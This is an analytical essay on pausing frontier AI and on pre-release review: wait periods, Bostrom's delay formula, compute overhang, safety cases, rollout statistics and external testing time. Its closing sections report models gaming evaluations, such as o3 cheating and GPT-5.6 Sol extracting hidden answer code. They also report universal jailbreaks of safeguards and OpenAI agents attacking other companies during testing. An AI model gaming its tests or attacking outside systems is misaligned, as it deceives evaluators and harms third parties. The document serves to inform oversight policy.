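On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among them, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement had 1,324 signatories when Willison (2026) listed some of them in *2nd August 2026*, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the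 frontier of automated AI development". They feared that automated research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to the text reproduced in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement did not call for a stop or a pause. That probably helps explain why so many people signed it, since people who disagree about whether or when to slow down can still agree that it should be possible. The statement is strong evidence that insiders are worried, but it named no duration, so it gives little guidance on how long a pause should last.

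### Two weeks, six weeks and ninety days

Companies then began to pause training briefly on their own. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group. In September, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if its safety and security work was not satisfactory by then.

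In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a different kind of timing rule. A developer that had built a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggested that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency lengthen it. Anthropic would start with 14 days. In February it had held Mythos Preview back from its staff for only 24 hours.

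In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week delay to pre-training would push dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

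The difference arises because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while a single training run waits, whereas a waiting period repeatedly slows the research itself. All the figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so the ranking is more useful than the exact numbers. The ranking suggests that a pause limited to large training runs, as FLI proposed in 2023, would now gain much less time than its length implies.

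Lifland thinks making the risk from AI very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore argues that the US should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, Lifland would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei, by contrast, still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

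Much of this dispute depends on whether others would stop too. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound all the relevant parties. If Amodei thinks it would be, the disagreement is about diplomacy; otherwise, he must think the benefits of continuing outweigh the remaining danger even without a race. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

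### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long a delay would do more good than harm. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Launching it might kill everyone. Waiting makes the launch safer, but about 170,000 people die each day of the delay, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them.

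The calculation covers only people alive today. They have an average of 40 years left, and Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years.

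A choice of dates makes the answer more cautious. The best delay, in years, is:

t = (1/r) · ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the number inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

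Suppose p is 20% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by two percentage points, to 18%. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but they would have had a 20% chance of being killed by the launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is also about two points. Waiting is barely worthwhile, and the formula gives a delay of eight months. Other values give very different answers.

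| Chance that an immediate launch kills everyone | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A delay helps most when the danger is high and safety research makes steady progress. If research achieves almost nothing, people die waiting for a launch that is hardly any safer. If it moves very fast, a short delay is enough. Nobody has measured the risk or the rate of progress, so the table can't be used to choose a date. It does show that someone who favours a long pause needs to believe that safety research will make substantial progress during it.

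The results also depend heavily on who counts. Bostrom leaves out people who might be born later, and extinction would prevent all of them from existing. The paper cites Bostrom's earlier work showing that very long delays can be justified if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said that counting only existing people was not the view they would endorse, all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

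### When the pause should fall

Bostrom also argues that a pause is most useful late, after developers have built a system capable enough to be dangerous and before they deploy it widely. Researchers can then test the actual system instead of guessing how it will work, and can use it to help with safety research. Bostrom assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, and much slower gains after that. On these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In some cases it is better to reach the dangerous stage sooner, to have more time at that stage.

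Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview gives some support to pausing late, since the most worrying behaviour appeared only when staff were using the real model. The OpenAI incident counts against it, because OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during the kind of testing that a late pause is meant to allow. Bostrom's basic formula leaves out this risk, since it places all the danger from the AI at the moment of launch. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once such systems exist, and finds that pauses should then be shorter. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that developers should finish securing their test computers before they train the dangerous model.

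The length and risks of a pause also depend on who imposes it. A leading company can pause without a new regulator, and its pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom notes that present leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might push work into the military or become permanent.

Bostrom also warns that calls for a pause can make later warnings less credible if nobody listens and no disaster follows. The 2023 letter is a partial counterexample. Companies ignored it and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later more than a thousand of their employees asked for the means to slow down.

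### The overhang objection

A pause might cause problems later even if everyone obeyed it. Companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods, then use everything at once when the pause ended. Critics call this unused capacity an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could make matters worse, because progress would come in a sudden jump and society would have had no chance to adapt to weaker models first.

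The size of the jump depends on how fast chips accumulate. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. At that rate, sales would grow by a factor of 2^(6/9), or about 1.6, in six months. A developer trains on its old chips as well as its new ones, so total capacity is a better guide than new sales. Epoch AI estimated that total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which is also about 1.6 times in six months.

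Suppose a developer always uses the same share of its chips for its largest training run. Without a pause, it trains a model with one unit of computation in January and another with 1.6 units in July. With a pause from January to July, it skips the January model and trains the 1.6-unit model as soon as the pause ends. That model is no larger than it would have been without the pause, but people lose the chance to learn from the smaller one. The effect of any fixed pause is also limited, because the developer in this example is back on its original path by July, apart from whatever it would have learned from the January run.

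The jump grows quickly with the length of the pause. The last column shows what would happen if governments halved the growth of computing power.

| Length of pause | Growth if capacity doubles every 9 months | Growth if capacity doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| Six months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| One year | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Two years | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
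| Three years | 16 times | 4 times |

Anthropic's 2024 policy required new dangerous-capability tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute. At the present rate, growth in chips alone would take 18 months to produce such a rise, so the objection is weak against a six-month pause but strong against a three-year one. It was stronger in 2023, when quarterly chip sales were growing about sixfold a year, or about 2.4 times in six months.

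Better methods would make the jump larger. If they also doubled what each chip could achieve every nine months, a figure chosen only for illustration, the six-month jump would be about 2.5 times instead of 1.6. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's delayed training run suggests that better methods may be the more serious part of the objection, since nearly all progress continues when only the run stops.

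One reply is to limit chips as well. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips that only run approved models, so people would keep the benefits of existing AI. The overhang would shrink as old training chips went out of use. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more because so few companies control the supply. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German company.

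This proposal answers the objection better than any other reply, but it is the hardest to arrange. The US and China would both have to agree, and outsiders would have to be able to spot large secret training runs. More efficient training methods would gradually make the remaining chips more dangerous. The proposal is also far too slow for a six-month pause, because most of the old chips would still be working at the end of it.

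Developers could instead resume in steps. After a six-month pause, a company might catch up with its normal path over the following year by training a slightly larger model every two months. Each model would need about 1.26 times the computing power of the last, compared with about 1.17 times on the normal path, and no single step would come near 1.6 times. Testers could examine every model before the next began training. However, somebody would have to enforce the steps after the pause ended, which would turn a fixed pause into an agreement about the pace of training.

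Supporters can also accept that a jump will come and argue that the extra time is worth it. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, reveal a lot about what goes wrong. Anthropic says its six-week delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, and the company might have fixed many of them anyway. But such fixes are much less useful once a model can exploit the flaws.

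A pause meant for repairs has to come early. So does one meant for treaty talks, which get harder once a country thinks it is about to win. Tests of a finished system have to wait until it exists. A single six-month pause can't come early enough for the repairs and late enough for the tests, so its supporters need to say which of the two it is for.

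## The case for conditions instead of dates, and the case against gates

A six-month pause ends after six months even if nobody has fixed the problem that prompted it. Critics who would rather rely on evidence want a developer to release a model once it passes defined tests, widen access in steps and stop if measured harm rises. Opponents of government gates, by contrast, don't want officials to hold up a release at all, whether for a set time or until the model passes a test.

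### Thresholds and safety cases

A condition-based gate needs a stated level of danger at which the developer must act. Developers call this level a capability threshold and use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's "critical" category for cyber capability, which brought stricter safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, works this way. For example, the threshold might be breaking into a well-defended test network in at least one attempt out of 20. The developer could release a model that tested below this threshold the same day, but would have to hold back a model that reached it until its safeguards were ready. A thirty-day wait would help only if someone spent it building those safeguards.

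One test score rarely shows whether a release is safe, so a developer can also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades, though their equipment changes far more slowly than AI models. For a chatbot with strong hacking skills, the main claim might be that public access will not noticeably help criminals. The developer could support this claim by showing that filters catch nearly all requests for help with attacks and that staff can close a new loophole within a day. A reviewer would then look for the weakest part of the argument. If testers had tried the filters only in English, for instance, the developer would have to test them in other languages before release.

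A written safety case might have made the June dispute over Fable 5 easier to resolve. When another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, officials could have named the claim in the safety case that no longer held. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, writes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the government instead relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation.

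Some people who disagree about who should judge the evidence still agree that a model's release should depend on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept what AI produces on "institutional faith". In May the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested releasing risky models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to the advocacy group Encode. Hassett meant a government test, whereas OpenAI used its own standard when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

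A safety case is only as complete as its list of things that could go wrong, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. They also find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier models. Two competent reviewers could therefore read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions. They would be much less likely to disagree about whether a fixed waiting period had ended.

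### What a gradual rollout can detect

Tests before release can't cover everything that millions of people will try. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that "you cannot purely think your way to safety". He thinks developers need large-scale use to learn which safeguards work and which only hinder users. In a gradual rollout, the developer releases a model to its own staff, then to a small share of users, then to everyone, and checks for harm at each step.

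Suppose a serious fault appears on average once in every 100,000 conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in n conversations is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

With 100,000 conversations the chance is about 63%, and with 300,000 it is 95%. The table applies this to four invented releases.

| Who has access | Conversations a day | Chance the fault appears on day one | Chance within 30 days | Time to reach 95% |
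|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trusted partners | 1,000 | 1% | 26% | 300 days |
| All users of a small developer | 10,000 | 10% | 95% | 30 days |
| 1% of a large developer's users | 100,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 3 days |
| All of a large developer's users | 10 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 43 minutes |

The partners would probably miss the fault in a month, while the large developer's users would run into it within the first hour. A rule that sets only a number of days therefore does little to determine how much anyone will learn. For 12 days, only a limited group had access to GPT-5.6, including roughly 20 partners with access to its strongest version. If 20 partners each held 50 conversations a day, they would have about an 11% chance of running into such a fault in that time.

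Releasing a model to everyone at once finds faults fastest, but each fault may harm someone before it is discovered. At full traffic the fault in this example occurs about 100 times a day. If the developer takes two days to notice and reverse it, it affects about 200 conversations, compared with two if only 1% of users have the model.

Those two days are enough only if somebody notices every occurrence of the fault. If users and monitoring software recognise only one occurrence in ten, the developer needs three million conversations, not 300,000, for a 95% chance of catching the fault. That takes 30 days with 1% of users, and the fault will on average have occurred ten times by the time it is first caught. Some faults also go unreported because people like them. GPT-4o's flattery was blatant enough to draw complaints within days, but a milder version might have lasted for months.

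A promise to stop a rollout "if harm rises" needs numbers too. Suppose the old model had a fault once in 100,000 conversations and the new one has it twice as often. In 300,000 conversations, the developer would expect three cases from the old model and six from the new one. But the old model would produce six or more by chance about 8% of the time, so six cases are weak evidence that the new model is worse. With three million conversations, the expected counts are 30 and 60, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference. Before the rollout starts, the developer should therefore state how large a rise would stop it and how many conversations it needs to detect that rise.

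The calculation assumes that every conversation has the same independent chance of going wrong, which fits accidents better than attacks. An attacker searches for faults on purpose, and one who finds a loophole while 1% of users have the model can keep it secret until everyone has the model. Trusted partners who look only for software flaws may never ask a medical question that would reveal a serious failure.

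### Who sets the conditions

The main weakness of conditions is that a developer can often set them itself and loosen them later. In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached, or came close to, a dangerous capability without adequate protection. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* calls this provision worrisome because it makes safety depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic's reason was understandable, since one company's safeguards do little good if another releases the same capability without them. Anthropic has since replaced that version, but developers still have an incentive to loosen their conditions when a rival goes ahead without safeguards.

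Ball proposes that the government license independent private auditors, perhaps one for cyber risks and another for biology, to check whether the largest AI companies follow their own published safety frameworks. Congress could make certification compulsory, or reward it with government contracts or some protection from lawsuits. Ball prefers private bodies because they can pay experts more and buy computing power faster than a government agency can.

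Ball concedes that the auditors would at first check companies against rules the companies wrote themselves. Ball argues that nobody yet knows how to write excellent rules and that the leading developers are best placed to try. That may be true, but critics worry most about companies writing their own rules, and the scheme would be weakest on that point in its early years. Ball expects the auditors to learn enough to write common standards after a few years.

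In Ball's scheme, the auditor examines the whole company, an approach Ball and a co-author had already argued for in Ball (2025). One of Ball's reasons for this also counts against timing rules. Developers may eventually update a model's weights every day, or keep different weights for each user, which would leave no obvious release date from which to count thirty days.

Supporters of a fixed period can reply that outsiders need only two dates to check it: the day testers received the model and the day the public did. A company under commercial pressure can persuade itself that a narrowly failed test is a pass, but outsiders would see that it had cut the wait short. Politicians can still shorten a fixed period, as when the US review fell from 90 days to 30 before it began. A company could also wait the full 30 days without anyone finishing a test.

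### Lost ground to China

Few critics of the US order want no rules at all. The investor Marc Andreessen comes closest. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* quotes him arguing that regulating frontier AI would "impose tyranny". Others object more narrowly that gates slow American companies down.

Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reported that President Trump gave this as a reason for postponing the signing in May. David Sacks had made the same case to him. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington", according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*.

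Ball adds that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors match it, so each week of delay takes away some of the most profitable time. If that period lasted four months, a thirty-day delay that did not apply to foreign rivals would remove a quarter of it. Ball also fears that investors who financed data centres hoping for worldwide sales could panic if the government allowed only a hundred or so companies to buy.

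A good reply is that research can continue while a release waits, so a constant thirty-day wait keeps the public thirty days behind and the gap doesn't grow with each new model. Epoch AI estimated a lead of six to seven months over open-weight models. In public releases, a thirty-day wait would use up roughly 15% of that lead, but a ninety-day wait would use up nearly half.

This reply depends on testers keeping up with releases. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a three-month stretch with six model releases, or about one every 15 days. If all six needed review, an agency would have two models under review at any time with a thirty-day period and six with a ninety-day one. An agency that could review only one at a time would need six months to finish all six at thirty days each, and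 the wait would grow with every release.

The commercial danger is more convincing than the technological one, because customers have cheap alternatives. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that a million tokens (word fragments) of output cost about $0.87 from the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro and $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A business that couldn't get the best American model might decide that DeepSeek's was good enough, even though it was weaker.

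The Council on Foreign Relations notes that other models may soon match the cyber skills that prompted the order, and that researchers have already reproduced some of Mythos Preview's reasoning about software flaws with open-weight models. Opponents think this makes a gate on American companies pointless. But it also leaves defenders little time to prepare, which is a reason to give them early access while American companies still lead.

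### Favouritism

Londoño objects that officials could use a gate to reward friends and punish enemies. The order gives the government a role in choosing which trusted partners get a model early, and Londoño said this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. The fear is worth taking seriously because, the article reports, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before the company announced Mythos Preview. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued.

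The order leaves officials plenty of room for favouritism because it never defines "trusted partner", an omission the legal site Just Security points out. Even before Trump signed it, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos Preview from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials cited security, and they may have been right, but the companies left out had no published standard to check the decision against.

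By July, Londoño was calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", a criticism the Center for American Progress shares. Londoño concluded from the Fable episode that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The episode doesn't quite support that. It is better evidence that cooperating doesn't protect a company, because Anthropic said it had tested Fable with officials and received assurances that the model was safe.

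In August, Londoño also asked, in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), whether victims can still hold a company liable if it makes a false safety claim and the government clears the model anyway. A law could settle this with one sentence stating that clearance is no defence in court.

Londoño does support some rules. In June Londoño told The Register that the order was "a step in the right direction", though imperfect (*Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*). Londoño considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but thinks it would at least offer congressional oversight and technical grounds for decisions. The July article calls for clear rules from Congress that apply only to significant risks.

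Frazier and Rozenshtein reply that abandoning formal review would not keep the government out. Officials would still seek access to models through private calls, on different terms each time. Transformer's article argues that any government will act once models are dangerous enough, however much it dislikes regulation. The suspension of Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order supports both arguments, since officials improvised before they had a framework. Vague conditions also leave far more room for favouritism than fixed periods do, because an official can decide when each model is "safe enough" instead of having to give every company the same thirty days.

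### Large firms and open development

A gate can favour established companies even if officials are fair, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers, security clearances and waiting over many products. Stout, a scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), warned that voluntary review could become gatekeeping that favours incumbents. But ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* also quotes Stout praising the order, which does not require every model to have "a federal permission slip".

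The secrecy of the August framework made this worse. More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). The White House had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its August preview.

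Publishing the framework would remove that advantage without shortening anyone's review. Defenders of the order can add that it covers only the most capable models, which few small firms can afford to train. That defence will weaken with time because, as Ball points out, a capability that takes enormous computing power today will take much less in 6, 12 or 18 months, so smaller developers may eventually cross a threshold that only the largest ones reach now.

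The problem is harder for open development, because a company that publishes its weights cannot limit them to trusted partners first and still let everyone study and adapt them. A small group that fine-tunes an open-weight model may have nobody who can spend a month answering officials' questions. Ball argues more broadly that a society discovers the uses of a new technology by spreading it, and that restricting the best AI to those who already hold power is dangerous in a democracy.

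But a gate on these irreversible releases could be narrow. Most open-weight models are far below the frontier, so a gate that applied only above a published capability threshold would leave nearly all open development unaffected. For the few models above it, the benefits of openness would arrive some weeks late, which seems a small drawback if testers use the time.

### Ball and Kokotajlo on the order

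After Trump called off the signing in May, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, reportedly agreed that the draft's review scheme was probably worse than nothing. They are unlikely allies, but their agreement is weak evidence about gates in general.

When Trump signed the revised order, Ball called it a small-to-medium mistake. In an essay later that month, Ball described it as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complained that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get approval. Ball also doubted that intelligence agencies could make a model safer in thirty days, but called the underlying security concerns serious and agreed with the administration that something must be done.

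Kokotajlo wants governments to do much more. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A secret, voluntary review of cyber skills would do little for any of those aims. A reasonable guess is that Kokotajlo found the draft too weak or too secretive, whereas Ball found it too close to licensing, but the proposal is not an assessment of the order.

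### Combining a wait with a test

A rule can require both a minimum wait and a passed test, so that the release date is whichever comes later. With a 14-day minimum, a model that passes on day 5 is released on day 14, one that passes on day 40 is released on day 40, and one that never passes is never released. The minimum protects testers from pressure to finish early, and the test prevents a dangerous model from being released just because the wait is over. But the developer no longer knows the latest possible release date, so the rule also needs a deadline by which testers must explain what the model failed.

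Drug regulation already combines requirements in this way. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on them. They warn that simply copying the system would work badly for frontier AI. The American order already contains some of what a less ambitious version would need. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order provides the basis for a mandatory system, even though it rules out compulsory licences. Congress could use the order's benchmark to decide which models must go through a test and a wait, and allow all others to be released immediately.

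A minimum amount of use could replace the minimum number of days. For example, a developer might have to complete 300,000 monitored conversations with 1% of its users before it could offer a hosted model to everyone. A large company with 10 million conversations a day would meet this requirement in three days. A small one with 10,000 a day would need 3,000 days. To finish sooner, it would have to open the model to a larger share of its users or pay testers to use it.

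Developers of open-weight models could go through the same steps with a hosted version before publishing the weights. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days first. At 100,000 monitored conversations a day, that would have been more than enough time to reach 300,000. A hosted trial can reveal accidents, but not what people will do once they can remove the safeguards. For that, testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves before publication and measure what the model can then do.

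## Whether more testing time finds more faults

Every rule that makes a developer wait depends on testers finding more faults with more time. Published evidence supports this for some faults, such as safeguard loopholes that take patience to find. In other cases, testers had the wrong version of the model, lacked a suitable test or had no power to stop the launch, so more time alone would have changed little.

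### How long outside testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One of them called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

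Testing time was also short for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and write that outside testers still get "days rather than weeks".

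Practice has since become more uneven. Four private teams spent more than a month attacking the safeguards of GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June 2026. They had 23 days before trusted partners received the model, and the rest of their work overlapped with the limited launch. In September, Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Durations for the US government's tests are harder to find. OpenAI listed the US institute among the testers of o3 without giving a duration, and the thirty-day review does not require anyone to publish one.

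The details below come from METR's notes on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its note on GPT-5.6 (METR, 2026), OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Those on GPT-5.5 come from Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that works for many different forbidden requests.

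| Model | Outside tester | Time | Version | Main finding | Unfinished or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week before release | Earlier snapshot | Ability between two older models | Only preliminary tests |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier snapshots | Attempts to cheat in about 1% of runs | Tests with better supporting software |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Not stated | Earlier snapshot for part of the work | Ability in line with the trend | Like-for-like comparison with OpenAI's own coding software |
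| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | Six hours of expert attacks | Before OpenAI's final repairs | A universal jailbreak | Whether the final safeguards worked |
| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | AISI | Several rounds, length not stated | Safeguards revised between rounds | Universal jailbreaks in every round | AISI expected to find more |
| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | Four private teams | More than a month | Safeguards revised during testing | Weaknesses that OpenAI fixed before launch | Testing continued after launch |
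| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final | Frequent cheating | No reliable measure of ability |

### What extra days can find

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote before February 2025, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If they find something worrying, experts spend one or two weeks probing the model by hand and devising new attacks. The most thorough tests, which can include trials of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, take several weeks.

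If "a few days" means three and "several weeks" means three weeks, testing a model that needed all three levels in turn would take 31 to 38 days, not counting time to check and write up the results. A 14-day review would leave time for the first two levels at best. A 30-day review would cut the third short, and a 90-day review would leave ample time for all three. Testers could save time by starting the slow work immediately, and automation may have made testing faster since these estimates were made. But the estimates are the closest thing to a published basis for choosing between 14, 30 and 90 days.

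Testers' accounts also suggest that time matters. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software. METR expected more effort to bring out higher performance. Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview missed the most worrying behaviour, and Anthropic partly blamed the short window.

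Extra time also lets testers check the tests. METR read through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failed runs and found seven faulty tasks, some of which required tools the model didn't have. METR measures ability by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. Leaving out the seven tasks raised that figure from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The correction did not change METR's view of the risk, but a difference of that size could matter for a model near a danger threshold. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company corrected health scores from a misconfigured test 19 days after the model's release.

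Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with longer access miss fewer dangerous abilities and are less likely to overstate the ones they find, because they can design tests for the particular model, repeat them and correct problems in them. The drawbacks are that the developer's staff must support the testers for longer and the release may be delayed.

How many more faults a team finds in a longer review depends on how hard the faults are to find. Suppose the team has the same chance of finding a particular fault each day. The table gives the chance that the team finds that fault before the review ends.

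| Chance per day | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 13% | 26% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| None, because no test could reveal it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Extending testing from 30 days to 90 helps little in finding easy faults but a lot in finding moderately hard ones. Three teams working independently for 30 days would do as well as one team working for 90. A government that can't persuade developers to accept a longer wait could therefore hire more testers, provided they don't all try the same things.

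### Computing time and working hours

The number of days a review lasts is a poor measure of how much testing was done. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, counted as hours on an A100, an older AI chip. That much computation would take about 80 years on one A100, about 29 days on a thousand and about three days on ten thousand. A rule that counted only days would treat the 29-day search and the three-day search very differently, although both involve the same amount of computation.

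The best attack found by the automated search initially let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and OpenAI's repairs reduced that to zero. Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, which shows that even a huge automated search can leave loopholes that skilled people find quickly. AISI had help that real attackers would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and live feedback from the filters, so its speed doesn't indicate how fast a criminal would succeed.

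OpenAI reported the same figure, over 700,000 hours, when it opened the limited preview on 26 June and in the system card of 9 July. It said that testing continued in between, but readers cannot tell from the published total how much was done in those 13 days.

Computing budgets also affect how capable a model appears. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter hacking tasks, so that it can compare models over time. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated attacks on company networks, and thinks performance would probably still improve with more (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Two teams testing the same model for the same number of days could therefore reach quite different conclusions about how dangerous it was if their token budgets differed.

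### The wrong version or the wrong test

Days of testing an early version may reveal little about the model people eventually get. After testing Claude Mythos Preview before its release, AISI received a newer snapshot of the same model. The newer snapshot completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had completed before, which it completed in three out of ten attempts. A longer test of the earlier snapshot might have missed this ability.

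Safeguards have the same problem. OpenAI said it had fixed the loophole that AISI found in GPT-5.5, and that attackers it hired had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A few extra days of testing would probably have helped if they came after the repairs. A rule reserving the last five days of a review for the final version would have helped more than adding five days at the start.

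METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol but still could not measure its ability reliably. The model kept exploiting flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software. It estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Another month of running the same tests would not have solved the problem, because METR needed tests that were harder to cheat on.

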